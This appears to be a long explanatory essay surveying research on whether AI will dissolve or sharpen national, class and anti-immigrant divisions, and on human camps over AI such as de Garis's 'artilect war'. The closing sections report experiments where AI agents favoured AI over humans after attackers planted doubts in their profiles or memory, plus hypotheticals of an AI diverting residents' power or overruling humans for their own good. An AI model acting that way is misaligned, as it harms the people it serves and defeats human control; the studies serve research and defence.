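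The participants' behaviour hardly changed. Those who heard the common-identity argument said they were slightly more willing to act on immigrants' behalf, for example by petitioning, but the overall difference between the four conditions was not statistically significant. Participants could also leave their email address with three organisations that help immigrants, but few did, whatever the chatbot had argued.

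When asked afterwards what the chatbot had mostly talked about, 65 percent of those who received the common-identity message gave the wrong answer. Almost half of these people thought it had argued for dual identities. The researchers kept them in the analysis, so the condition measures the effect of receiving the message, whether or not people understood it as intended. Many Americans may take "we are all Americans" to mean that immigrants can be American and something else too.

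This experiment is weak evidence that AI will dissolve nations, because the larger group the chatbot promoted was itself a nation. If the chatbot's effect lasted, more people would count as American, but being American would matter as much as before. Neither experiment measured how attached people were to their own group.

*GroupEnvoy* (Hata, Chujo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can also stand in for the other group. Some Japanese students worked on a task while talking to a chatbot that spoke for Chinese students, using a record of those students' own discussion. Others read the same material as a document. Attitudes improved on most measures in both conditions, and the chatbot's advantage was not statistically significant. Some students relied on the chatbot instead of imagining the Chinese students' point of view themselves, and because it spoke for the group as a whole,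 the individuals behind it were hard to see.

### Companions instead of groups

If AI weakens groups by replacing what they provide, the first signs should appear among people who use it for company. In the Gallup survey of 15,925 young people in 16 countries, 33 percent in the typical country had used AI as a companion or friend. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) reports that the figure was 50 percent among daily AI users. The samples were representative only in Kenya and South Africa, so the percentages are rough.

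The survey shows little sign so far that in-person friendships are being replaced. In the typical country, 93 percent of the young people had a close friend they saw in person, and Pplware reports that only 4 percent had online friendships but no such friend. Gallup's researchers infer that online friendships add to in-person ones, but they say the data cannot settle whether AI does the same. Young people who used AI as a companion had about 70 percent higher odds of serious loneliness, which could mean that AI isolates people, that isolated people turn to AI, or that something else causes both.

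Having friends is different from belonging to a group, however, since a teenager might keep every friend and still leave the church youth club. The survey's figures on trusted adults are more relevant. Among respondents with no trusted adult outside the family, 10 percent had no friends of any kind the survey measured, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Congregations, sports clubs and unions are among the places where young people meet such adults. If a chatbot's advice made a coach or an imam seem unnecessary, young people could lose the chance to meet others through that adult, as well as the adult's advice. The group with no friends was small, though, and the survey did not ask where respondents had met the adults.

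The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University estimates in *The Rise of AI Companions* that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI. Many of these users say it gives them comfort, confidence and good advice, but a majority also predict that AI will deepen isolation and loneliness.

### Why the identities might last

Identities often outlast the conditions that produced them. The political scientists Geoffrey Evans and Jonathan Mellon found that about 60 percent of people in Britain called themselves working class in 2015, the same share as in 1983, although only about a quarter did routine or semi-routine work by then. In Northern Ireland, many people who no longer go to church still consider themselves Protestant or Catholic. Defenders of the functional view can reply that such identities depend on family memory, and that people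 whose grandparents were the last to do manual work may not keep theirs. That may be right, but the decline would take generations, and AI is changing much faster. Old loyalties would still be strong during the years when AI changed work and government the most.

People who lose status at work may also become more attached to their nation or faith. Social identity theory suggests that those who can no longer take pride in their trade will look for another group to be proud of. Moses Shayo (2009) found that in most rich democracies the poor identify with the nation more than the rich do, so a translator whose job goes to AI might become more patriotic. But Shayo's comparison does not show that losing income causes people to turn to the nation, and the villagers of Marienthal mostly withdrew after losing their jobs. The outcome may depend on whether a party or a preacher tries to recruit the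 newly unemployed. Politicians who need votes have a reason to do so even if the state no longer needs soldiers.

AI may reinforce the divide between "us" and "them". Tiancheng Hu and colleagues, in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2025), had dozens of models complete sentences that began with "We are" or "They are". The "we" sentences were far more likely to be positive and the "they" sentences far more likely to be negative, much as in human writing. Companions could make this worse by flattering people. More than a third of the users in the Elon survey said their chatbot agrees with them too much, and a chatbot that agrees with a nationalist is unlikely to weaken their nationalism. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI could produce more polarizing political narratives, faster than societies learn to resist them.

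The reply is that developers can change much of this. Hu and colleagues found that carefully selecting training data and further training models to follow instructions reduced the bias. The failure of the chatbot that told white Americans to see immigrants as separate is also mildly reassuring, though five rounds of conversation are a poor guide to the effects of using an AI companion for years. Developers would still have to want to make these changes, and a government or movement that built its own AI might prefer one loyal to it.

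### Isolated people and no wider group

Even if AI did weaken nations, religions and classes, people would not necessarily become more attached to humanity. People often learn to care about distant strangers through smaller groups. Churches collect money for famines abroad, unions support strikers in other countries, and schools teach children about the rest of the world. If a family stops going to church because AI answers its religious questions, it also stops hearing the church's appeals for famine relief.

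Some people might accept a weakening of every kind of group loyalty because it would give people less reason to fight, but it would also make it harder for them to act together. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which could make it harder for people to coordinate against their own loss of power. A population without strong unions, congregations or national movements would have few organisations through which to respond.

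## The case that AI would sharpen existing divisions

A few companies in a few countries own the strongest AI systems and decide who may use them and at what price. This weakens the idea that AI will make nations and classes fade, which assumes that everyone can use it. If ownership matters most, people will fight over AI much as they have fought over land, oil and factories, and they will do so as members of their existing groups. Nations would compete for an advantage that might prove permanent, and income would shift from workers to the owners of machines. Voters who couldn't get protection from AI might instead demand protection from foreigners.

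### National rivalry

Most inventions let one country gain without harming another. If Portugal gets better washing machines, Spain is no worse off. Weapons and anything else that settles disputes between rivals are different, because their value to a country depends on how much it has compared with the others.

Suppose two rival countries start with 100 units of power each, and AI raises one to 200 and the other to 150. If each country's chance of winning a confrontation equals its share of their combined power, the second country's chance falls from 50 percent to 150 ÷ 350, or 43 percent, even though its power has grown. If small leads count for more, so that the chances depend on the squares of the two numbers, it falls to 36 percent, and with fourth powers to 24 percent. Economists who study contests call this exponent the contest's decisiveness. The more decisive AI makes the contest,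 the more a country has to worry about its rival's progress, even while its citizens are getting richer.

AI may be unusually decisive because it can find holes in a rival's computer networks and speed up the research that produces better AI, so a small lead may grow. *The AI backlash is only getting started*, an Economist article republished by Mint, warns that if American voters force their government to hold AI back, the country could cede the lead, and the military capabilities that go with it, to China. It adds that few countries have caught up with the first to industrialise, so Europe and Canada might never recover from sitting AI out. But Germany and the United States overtook Britain within about a century, and Japan and South Korea later caught up with much of Europe, which weakens the comparison.

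Rivalry over AI can strengthen national loyalty only if people feel it as their own. Intergroup threat theory gives some reason to expect this, since a rival with stronger AI is a realistic threat to everyone in the country, rich or poor. Governments also have a reason to encourage the feeling. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire calls for the United States to regulate AI at home, share the gains broadly and maximise its lead over China. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state with AI will stop needing its citizens, but under McGuire's plan the state still needs voters to tolerate the disruption, and it gives them a share of the gains in return.

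American voters don't seem keen on racing other countries in AI. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, from Blue Rose Research, reports a March 2026 poll that asked 6,594 people to choose between two priorities for the government. One was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits. The other was to encourage those companies to innovate so that America outcompetes the world, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. Help for workers won by 58 percent to 20, and by 50 to 24 among Trump voters. The firm tests messages that win support for Democrats, and its wording makes the race sound unattractive. The answers also don't show indifference to the nation, because the workers in the winning option were American.

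### Sovereign AI

Countries that can't win the AI race can still try to avoid depending on the winner. The United States and China have about 90 percent of the world's computing power, and both have used other countries' dependence as leverage. China has restricted exports of rare earths, and the United States has used Europe's reliance on its military protection to win trade concessions. "Sovereign AI" usually means AI that a country builds or runs itself so that foreigners cannot cut it off. A country can train its own model, or it can take the cheaper option of running a foreign model in a domestic data centre, which still leaves it needing foreign chips and future versions of the model.

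Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, told a summit in Dubai in 2024 that every country should produce its own intelligence, because a model captures a country's culture and history. Nvidia stands to sell them the chips. South Korea has gone further than most in checking that its models are its own. In 2025 its government picked five teams to compete to build a national model, and early in 2026 it dropped Naver, one of the country's biggest internet companies, because part of Naver's model came from the Chinese firm Alibaba.

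Switzerland's Apertus is a friendlier example. Two universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in 2025, and anyone may use it. They trained it on more than a thousand languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. People can be proud of a model like that without wanting other countries' models to fail. National AI programmes will probably look more like Korea's if governments come to believe that AI determines who has power over whom.

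Nations may also drift apart because AI does different things for them. *الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الشرق والغرب !*, a column in the Saudi newspaper عكاظ, cites a 2026 poll in which 85 percent of respondents in China and 80 percent in India thought AI products did more good than harm, against 38 percent in the United States. It gives the economist Carl Benedikt Frey's explanation that AI competes with expensive experts in rich countries and supplies missing ones elsewhere. A rice farmer in Bihar with no access to an agronomist, for example, has more to gain from AI than a London lawyer.

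### Owners and workers

AI could also divide people within a country. Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which workers get 60 and owners 40. AI doubles the total, but machines do all the extra work and wages stay the same, so workers still get 60 while owners get 140. The workers are no poorer, but their share has halved to 30 percent, and the minimal-group experiments suggest they would mind this. If machines then took over the old jobs too, workers would lose the 60 and could no longer win it back by striking.

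By late 2026 owners were doing well, though perhaps not because of AI's abilities. Fortune reported in September that American profit margins were near postwar highs because firms had used AI as cover to raise prices while holding wages flat. A few workers have also gained bargaining power. Mint reported that workers at Samsung in South Korea threatened to strike for special payouts after profits from chipmaking soared. They could do so because the AI boom needs the chips they make, an advantage that translators and warehouse packers lack.

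In San Francisco, the phrase "permanent underclass" began as an inside joke among tech workers, with memes about how many months readers had left to escape, according to City Journal's *The Permanent Underclass Is Already Here*. Executives then began to discuss the idea seriously. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in January 2026 that AI could leave people with lower cognitive ability unemployed or on very low wages. That April, the journalist Jasmine Sun brought the phrase to a wider public in an essay for The New York Times. The essay's opening, which appears in RealClearMarkets' *Silicon Valley Is Bracing for a Permanent Underclass* (2026), says most people Sun knows in the industry think "the median person is screwed". Sun's *notes on AI, labor, and China* (2026) mentions interviews with more than 50 researchers, economists and policy people.

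The idea had reached the Chinese business press by December. 格隆 (2026), in *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念*, explains it to mean that class positions would freeze once AI can do all human work. The rich could have superintelligence earn money for them, while everyone else would be unemployable and live on benefits.

The memes were about getting out of the underclass, even if all this sounds like the start of a class identity. People who hope to escape a group have little reason to organise it, as with the students who pack boxes until they find a proper job. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in City Journal, thought the tech workers who spread the phrase feared being merely "bourgeois well-off" in a world where only oligarchs would have a good time. The evidence on jobs was also thin. Unemployment among American college graduates was around 5 percent, slightly above its 2023 level, and Sam Altman of OpenAI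 said he no longer expected a jobs apocalypse.

格隆 also doubts that today's elites would stay on top. About 7,000 families once held some 80 percent of the land in the British Isles, and their sons commanded the army, but industrial war killed young officers at a higher rate than ordinary soldiers, and the aristocracy's power did not last. AI may likewise end the power of people who live off scarce information or large organisations. Chegg, an American homework-help company, has lost more than 99.5 percent of its peak market value. This argument gives more reason to expect new owners than to expect ownership to stop mattering, since the big cloud companies are spending over $320 billion on computing power that others will have to rent from them.

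Americans' views of AI already differ by income. The column in عكاظ cites a 2026 survey in which 60 percent of households earning over $200,000 expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 26 percent of those earning under $50,000. Blue Rose Research concludes that voters see AI as a new tool of a system rigged for the elite. In its December 2025 poll, 64 percent agreed that things in America are rigged for the elite, but the question did not mention AI. More direct evidence comes from March 2026, when 56 percent distrusted leaders' claims that AI would create productivity that benefits everyone.

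Resentment of AI companies seems to cross party lines more easily than general resentment of the rich. Trump voters leaned 47 to 41 toward saying things are mostly fair rather than rigged, but by 46 to 30 they thought tech companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should pay for the jobs it eliminates. Campaigners have noticed, and one video script in Blue Rose's presentation includes the lines "They work for the bots. We work for you." The script links the bots to human opponents, so it uses AI to divide people instead of uniting them. This division may be hard to sustain, though, since 38 percent of Americans in the same firm's December poll had a retirement or investment account and would gain a little from rising profits.

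### Blaming foreigners

Adrian Wooldridge argues in an August 2026 Newsday column that people who lose control over their lives often look for someone to blame. He thinks tech bosses have made themselves obvious targets by warning of terrible consequences from AI and developing it anyway. Foreigners are also a target, partly because it is easier to be angry with foreign workers than with technological progress. In *The Coming AI Backlash* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Beatrice Magistro and her colleagues expect politicians to argue that if they can't shield people from robots, they can at least shield them from foreign competitors. Deportations rarely need new laws and produce numbers that a government can boast about, while retraining takes money and years.

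Layoffs often involve both AI and offshoring. The law firm Clifford Chance cut 10 percent of its business-services staff in London, citing AI, and moved work to India. A person who lost a job there could blame either.

In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues tested whether people react differently to the two. They ran a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies the details of scenarios to measure how much each detail affects people's judgments. The 6,000 participants, from the United States and Canada, each judged four scenarios, either all about companies adopting generative AI or all about companies moving work abroad. In one of the 81 scenarios, smartphone prices halved, a quarter of factory jobs disappeared and data science jobs grew by 25 percent.

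Participants, especially American Democrats, preferred AI to offshoring. This supports the displaced-blame argument, because it suggests people mind a disruption less when a machine causes it than when foreigners do. Participants also cared at least as much about prices as about jobs, so AI that lowered prices might provoke less anger than the forecasts of mass unemployment imply.

The team also asked what governments should do about the disruption. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant strong support, retraining averaged 4, limits on immigration 3.4 and limits on trade 3.2. *The Coming AI Backlash* reports that immigration limits were the most popular response among Republicans, averaging 4.0, ahead of retraining at around 3.5. But everyone in the survey had read about an economic shock, so the figures don't show how much of this support the shock produced. Many Republicans would presumably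 have wanted less immigration anyway.

In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 what would happen to profits, prices, wages and jobs if a firm adopted AI. They used a statistical method to group people with similar answers. The largest group, the "substituters" (37.5 percent), expected AI to replace workers and benefit only firms. The "complementers" (33.5 percent) expected AI to make workers better at their jobs, and the rest were sceptical of any effect or unsure.

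Substituters were more likely than complementers to want less immigration, particularly of low-skilled workers. In the United States they were also more likely to have voted for Trump in 2020, while in Canada they leaned towards the left-wing New Democrats. The same fear can therefore benefit very different parties. Complementers, however, were keener on restricting trade, which does not fit well with the idea that fear of machines makes people want to shut out foreigners generally. Laboratory and archival studies of automation give more direct evidence on whether the fear causes the hostility.

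A party that does not fear AI can also use it as an argument against immigration. *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2024) describes a proposal by the Parti Québécois in Canada to replace immigrant workers with automation and robots. The policy could add to the anxiety behind it, because fewer immigrants would mean higher labour costs, which would give firms another reason to automate.

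### How voters have reacted

Voting results do not yet show the backlash that these mechanisms predict, although earlier research found that industrial robots tended to help the far right. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) compared US counties between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections and found that votes moved towards the Democrats where firms advertised more AI jobs. An increase of about 0.1 percent in the share of AI vacancies went with a gain of 3.4 percentage points. The paper suggests that moderates rewarded the party in power for a good local economy and that the jobs attracted educated newcomers who lean left. The effect is very large for such a small change, so differences between tech-heavy counties and others may explain some of it. The study also measures places where AI brought jobs, and places where AI destroyed them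 might vote quite differently.

*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study of Western Europe, is a bigger problem for the class argument. It found that workers in jobs highly exposed to AI tend to expect it to raise their earnings and are less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right. If they are wrong about their earnings, their politics could change quickly.

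Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, analysed survey data from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Most people tended to see AI as replacing jobs, and those who did were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology. The researchers then ran experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Participants who read that AI would replace labour reported more erosion of trust in democracy, and less willingness to engage politically with AI's future, than those who read that it would create jobs. Some of this gap may exist because the news about job creation reassured the comparison group. In a release from LMU Munich, Granulo suggested that such beliefs could change if people heard that AI's future depends on democratic choices.

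People who lose trust in democracy might join a movement against the elite or against foreigners, or they might stay at home. The best evidence that they would not polarise comes from a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). Some participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by an invented politician, and others read nothing. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions, which matched the three statements. The table shows how much each statement changed the answers, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

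| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no significant change |

People were already worried before hearing from any politician. Among those who read no statement, 64 percent wanted intervention and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. The statements mostly persuaded people who had started with the opposite view. Those who still wanted to sign a petition after reading an optimistic or balanced statement were more likely to choose the balanced one. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces polarisation, and that this helps to explain why parties had mostly left the subject alone.

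This is compatible with the findings about immigration, because polarisation here means a split between people who sign optimistic and pessimistic petitions about AI. A country could agree about AI and still become more bitterly divided over foreigners or billionaires. The survey's nine policies included a robot tax, a universal income and breaking up tech monopolies, but no limits on immigration. Magistro and colleagues did offer that option, and many people chose it.

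The experiments agree less on political engagement. Granulo and colleagues found that the gloomy message made people less willing to engage, whereas Battiston and colleagues found that the hopeful and balanced messages made people less likely to sign a protest and the gloomy one did not. This is only a guess, but people who think AI will destroy jobs may see little point in trying to shape it and still sign a protest, while more hopeful people may see less to protest about.

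A single statement from an invented politician is also a mild test. Real politicians repeat themselves for months and tell voters whom to blame. When Battiston and colleagues went back to 2,991 of their participants about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared. The statements did increase polarisation among some people, including those in the jobs most exposed to AI and those neither working nor studying. The researchers compared many subgroups, so chance may explain some of these differences, but the case for sharper divisions is mainly about these people.

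The survey's age is also a limitation. It ran from 10 October to 4 November 2024, the day before a US presidential election in which, according to McGuire, AI was "a total nonfactor". By January 2026 AI still ranked only 29th of 39 issues in Blue Rose's polling, but it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. The Newsday column cites a poll in which 40 percent of Americans feared losing their job to technology, up from 28 percent two years earlier.

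The evidence on immigration dates from 2023, and the parties have moved since then. The Trump administration has allied itself with the big AI companies, although many Republican voters believe that AI replaces workers. Borwein and colleagues think Republican leaders could respond by redirecting that anxiety towards immigration. Democratic voters were less worried than Republicans about AI in 2023, but Democrats were promising limits on it in the 2026 midterm campaign. Both parties are also divided internally, so for now a politician who attacks the other party over AI risks annoying part of their own. City Journal's *Building Public Support for Artificial Intelligence* describes a right split between enthusiasts for growth and people worried about children and big tech, and a left split between critics of corporate power and believers in technological progress.

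## The case that humans would divide over the machines themselves

People can disagree about the machines themselves, including whether anyone should build minds greater than their own and what humans would owe such minds. These disagreements differ from the fights over AI among nations, classes and parties, which arise mainly because people want what AI can do or fear those who control it. On this view, AI creates a new "us" and "them" among humans.

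### De Garis's war

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on building artificial brains, makes the most dramatic version of this case. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), he forecast that who or what should be the dominant species on Earth would become the main issue in global politics. His book *The Artilect War* (2005) predicted that this dispute would lead to war, and a short paper of the same name sets out the steps. He expects "artilects", or artificial intellects, to be godlike, because he estimates that the human brain performs about 10¹⁶ basic operations a second and that an artilect the size of an asteroid could perform 10⁵².

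De Garis thinks humanity will split into three camps. Cosmists want to build artilects, because human concerns look petty in a universe of a trillion trillion stars and because creating a higher form of being would give scientists something like a religion. Terrans want to stop them, since artilects might one day decide that humans are pests and exterminate them. The third camp wants to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI* calls them Cyborgists. Some hope this would end the quarrel, but Terrans see little difference between an advanced cyborg and an artilect, and they are horrified at the thought of their children becoming either.

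De Garis argues that the Terrans have to strike before artilects exist, because afterwards they can no longer win. They would rather kill a few million Cosmists than let billions of people die. The Cosmists foresee this and arm themselves. De Garis expects the camps to form political parties, followed by assassinations of company bosses, sabotage of robot factories, a Terran coup against a world government and a war that kills billions.

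### Would the stakes lead to war?

The first steps of the argument are the easiest to accept. Operations per second don't measure intelligence, so the size of the gap between machines and humans is a guess, but the argument requires only that humans could not defeat the machines. People already disagree about whether to build such machines.

It is less clear that people disagree evenly or bitterly. De Garis asked his audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction, and the votes usually fell between 60–40 and 40–60. He concludes that an even split will make the conflict more bitter. But he also says that most of the voters, like himself, were highly ambivalent, and people who can see both sides are unlikely to kill for one of them. The voters had also chosen to attend a talk about artilects, so they may not represent the public. In a poll of Americans published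 by the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for limits on AI, 83 percent agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI". That statement doesn't mention anything people would have to give up, so the two results are hard to compare. If opinion is that lopsided, though, the Terrans could vote for a ban instead of going to war.

De Garis would reply that voters may not decide the matter. He expects the American and Chinese defence ministries to favour artilects because neither can let the other get ahead. But then the armies would all be on the Cosmist side, the Terrans in each country would be only a protest movement, and the most likely war would be between two countries that were both building artilects.

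The Terrans' arithmetic also gives them a reason not to attack first. With 8 billion people alive, killing 5 million Cosmists would save lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 5 million ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.06 percentage points, so a Terran who accepted this reasoning would be ready to kill over a very small risk. But de Garis says the Cosmists will be prepared and the war will kill billions. If it killed 4 billion, a first strike would have to cut the chance of extinction by more than 50 percentage points to save lives on average. Terrans could still start a war if they expected a quick victory, or if they also counted everyone who might be born in the future, which would make almost any death toll look acceptable.

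They would also have less drastic options. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and no major war followed. A government that feared artilects could bomb a data centre without exterminating the people who wanted to build them.

Other writers have looked for peaceful endings. Abbott (2012), in *Transhumanism's Dark Side*, quotes and criticises the Cosmist Giulio Prisco, who was confident that his side would not start the fighting, because education and civilisation are making people gentler. This doesn't help much, since de Garis expects the Terrans to strike first. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, describes a scenario in which the Cosmists leave Earth to the Terrans. The roboticist Hans Moravec had suggested that AIs in space might then leave the planet alone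 for some time, but the Terrans would have to trust that this would be long enough.

The forecast of billions of deaths comes from a graph of major wars, which shows 1 million dead in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Three points are not much to extrapolate from, and no war since 1945 has come close to continuing the trend. The graph might indicate how deadly a great war would be, but not how likely one is. Smaller-scale violence is easier to imagine, because a few people can attack an executive or burn down a factory regardless of how everyone else votes.

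### Today's camps

Some people welcome AI as humanity's successor. Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) describes intelligent machines as our descendants. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk, "AI Succession", that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and not fear it. Daniel Faggella, who writes about AI, uses the term "worthy successor" for a machine so capable and morally valuable that people would want it, rather than humanity, to decide the future of life.

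People in this camp rarely think they are siding with an outgroup, because they call machines children, and people normally count their children as "us". In the terms of the common ingroup identity model, they have enlarged their group to include AI, or have come to identify with intelligence rather than with a species. This looks like betrayal to people who haven't made that shift. Elon Musk has often said that Larry Page, a founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" for worrying about human survival. The camp is small, but its opponents take it seriously. The preamble of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) warns of an "influential fringe" that would alter or replace humanity.

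People can want to protect AI systems without wanting machines to take over. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that some AI systems may realistically be conscious or have interests of their own in the near future, so companies should start checking for this and planning how to respond. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a Terran policy, a ban until 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness, because the machines might suffer. The conflict is clearer over the law, since the declaration also calls for a ban on legal personhood for AI, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

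Users attached to a particular system have a narrower aim. When the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, many users grieved as though a partner had changed overnight. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested so loudly that the company soon restored it for paying customers. They were protesting against a company, and many of them disliked the newer model. A person can mourn GPT-4o without having any opinion about AI rights, so these users are far from being Cosmists.

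The campaigns that put humans first sound closest to de Garis's Terrans. Joe Allen, a conservative writer who worked on Steve Bannon's show *War Room*, was using the phrase "Humans First" by May 2025, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. He opposes transhumanism, the belief that technology can free people from human limits, and thinks Christians should too because it sets human invention above God's creation. The Tea Party veteran Amy Kremer now chairs an organisation called Humans First. She told a panel in Berkeley that AI systems cannot acquire souls or consciousness, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported in October 2026.

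De Garis's Terrans would try to stop artilects altogether, but Humans First calls itself "pro-innovation" on its website and does not support a national moratorium on data centres. It wants communities to be able to refuse them, and it praises "patriots" from rural areas that urban elites have forgotten. In Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026), Kremer compares the campaign to the Tea Party's revolt against elites. The group therefore identifies mostly with conservative Americans and sees mostly other humans as its opponents.

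The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) describes a March 2026 meeting in a church hall where MAGA conservatives and New Yorkers with other politics gathered to oppose big tech. A hostile Townhall article, *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), says that Humans First began as a bipartisan project with a start-up loan from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and now calls itself a conservative movement. It also reports that few people came to several of the protests in July. Within months, the old political identities seem to have absorbed the new one based on opposition to big tech.

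Other campaigns define their opponents differently. Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) blames billionaires such as Musk and Sam Altman for treating the whole world as their "test subjects", and describes AI as built on humanity's collective knowledge. Humans in Control, a cross-partisan group founded in January 2026, comes closer to speaking for humanity as a whole. Its long-term goal is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control.

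### What people make of an AI that thinks or feels

The camps could grow if AI systems came to seem more like minds. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this with 2,702 American adults. Participants read about Corion, an invented AI assistant. In one version Corion was autonomous, so when a breeze cooled the room it switched itself on, abandoned its calculations and read about wind. In another it was sentient and felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Other participants read that Corion lacked one or both capacities. The researchers then asked participants about AI in general, including how much moral concern it deserved, how harmful it might be and whether governments should ban advanced forms of it.

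Autonomy made people see AI as more harmful in all three experiments that tested it. In the first experiment the difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale, but in the largest, with 1,451 people, it was tiny. Sentience raised moral concern more consistently than it raised fear. Neither autonomy nor sentience reliably affected support for bans. Sentience increased that support in one experiment, reduced it in another and made no difference in a third.

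Autonomy raised moral concern as well as fear. The averages don't show whether the same people felt both, which would leave them as ambivalent as de Garis's audiences, or whether some became more protective while others became more afraid. Only the second would produce opposing camps. The study also didn't measure what participants thought of people who disagreed with them, so it is evidence about attitudes to AI, not hostility between humans. Reading a few paragraphs about an imaginary assistant may affect people less than living with a real one for years.

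### Conflicts of interests and of identities

The Terrans' fear raises the question of what a conflict between humans and machines would be about. A conflict of interests exists when one side's success deprives the other of something it needs. In a conflict of identities, at least one side sees the other as "them" and treats its members worse for that reason.

An AI system that runs a port could threaten nearby residents by diverting electricity from their homes to meet its loading targets, without having any attitude to them as a group. Even de Garis's artilects, which might exterminate humans as pests, fit this pattern, since farmers who poison rats are usually protecting grain. Conversely, AI agents might favour other AI agents over humans when sharing out something that hardly matters, without seriously harming anyone.

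The two kinds of conflict need different remedies. Persuading a machine to count humans as part of its own group might end a conflict of identities, but it would not change the port system's targets. A machine that saw humans as "us" could also overrule them for what it believed was their own good.

Machines can put humans at a disadvantage without either kind of conflict. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had language models choose between products and between research papers, based on descriptions written by humans or by models. The models mostly chose the descriptions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. The paper warns that AI agents making economic decisions might discriminate against humans in general. But a reanalysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. The models seem to share a taste in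 prose rather than a loyalty to their own kind. Even so, a person who writes their own job application could lose out to another person who has a chatbot write it.

### Do AI agents treat humans as "them"?

The most direct test of a conflict of identities is the experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which AI agents favoured their own group unless they thought the other group was human. Every agent ran on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini and played a pupil at the same school. In each round, an agent divided points between two other pupils by choosing one of 13 columns. In one version, column 1 gave 18 points to the pupil from the agent's own group and 6 to the pupil from the other group, while column 7 gave 12 to each. Two other versions changed how many points the pupil from the other group lost for each point the pupil from the agent's group gained.

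When both pupils were from the same group, the agents' average choice was close to column 7. The table shows their average choices when the pupils were from different groups, with lower numbers meaning more favouritism.

| What the agents were told | Other side loses 2 points per point gained | Loses 1 | Loses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other group are agents | 4.67 | 4.17 | 2.84 |
| The other group are humans | 6.73 | 6.72 | 6.95 |
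| Humans, but their profile says no real humans are present | 6.53 | 6.38 | 6.16 |
| Humans, but their memory suggests otherwise | 6.34 | 3.05 | 2.82 |
| Humans, with both changes | 6.02 | 2.88 | 2.22 |

The favouritism returned when the agents doubted that the humans were real. The researchers created this doubt by adding a statement to each agent's profile or sentences to its stored notes, such as a remark that the trials seemed more like a scripted study than a live interaction. They present this as an attack that someone could use against real people. A filter that rewrote unverified claims about identity before the agents stored them brought the averages back to between 6.7 and 7.

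The paper's title, *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, overstates this evidence. The agents were least fair when they had reason to think that the "humans" were not human, which was correct in this study because every counterpart was simulated. An agent could show the same bias against a real person it mistook for a machine, but that would be mistaken identity, not hostility to humans. The agents were also playing schoolchildren, so their ingroup was their classmates more than it was AI. And they were told that their own final outcome depended on how others allocated points, which gave them a selfish reason to favour a group that might reciprocate.

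The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the AI agents people now use for email or shopping, because it used one small model, made-up points and no real people. The researchers say they have not established whether the bias carries over to real deployments. An attacker would also need access to an agent's profile or memory, and anyone with that access could probably do more serious harm than making it less generous with points.

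A later study avoids the role-playing. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) told 12 models truthfully that they were AI assistants, then showed them seven other participants who all gave the same wrong answer to a question. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time when the participants had no labels, 17.4 percent when they were labelled as AI and 11.8 percent when they were labelled as human. The difference between the human-labelled and unlabelled conditions was not significant, so the models trusted AI peers more but did not clearly trust humans less. They may have assumed that unlabelled participants were human. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the effect of the labels.

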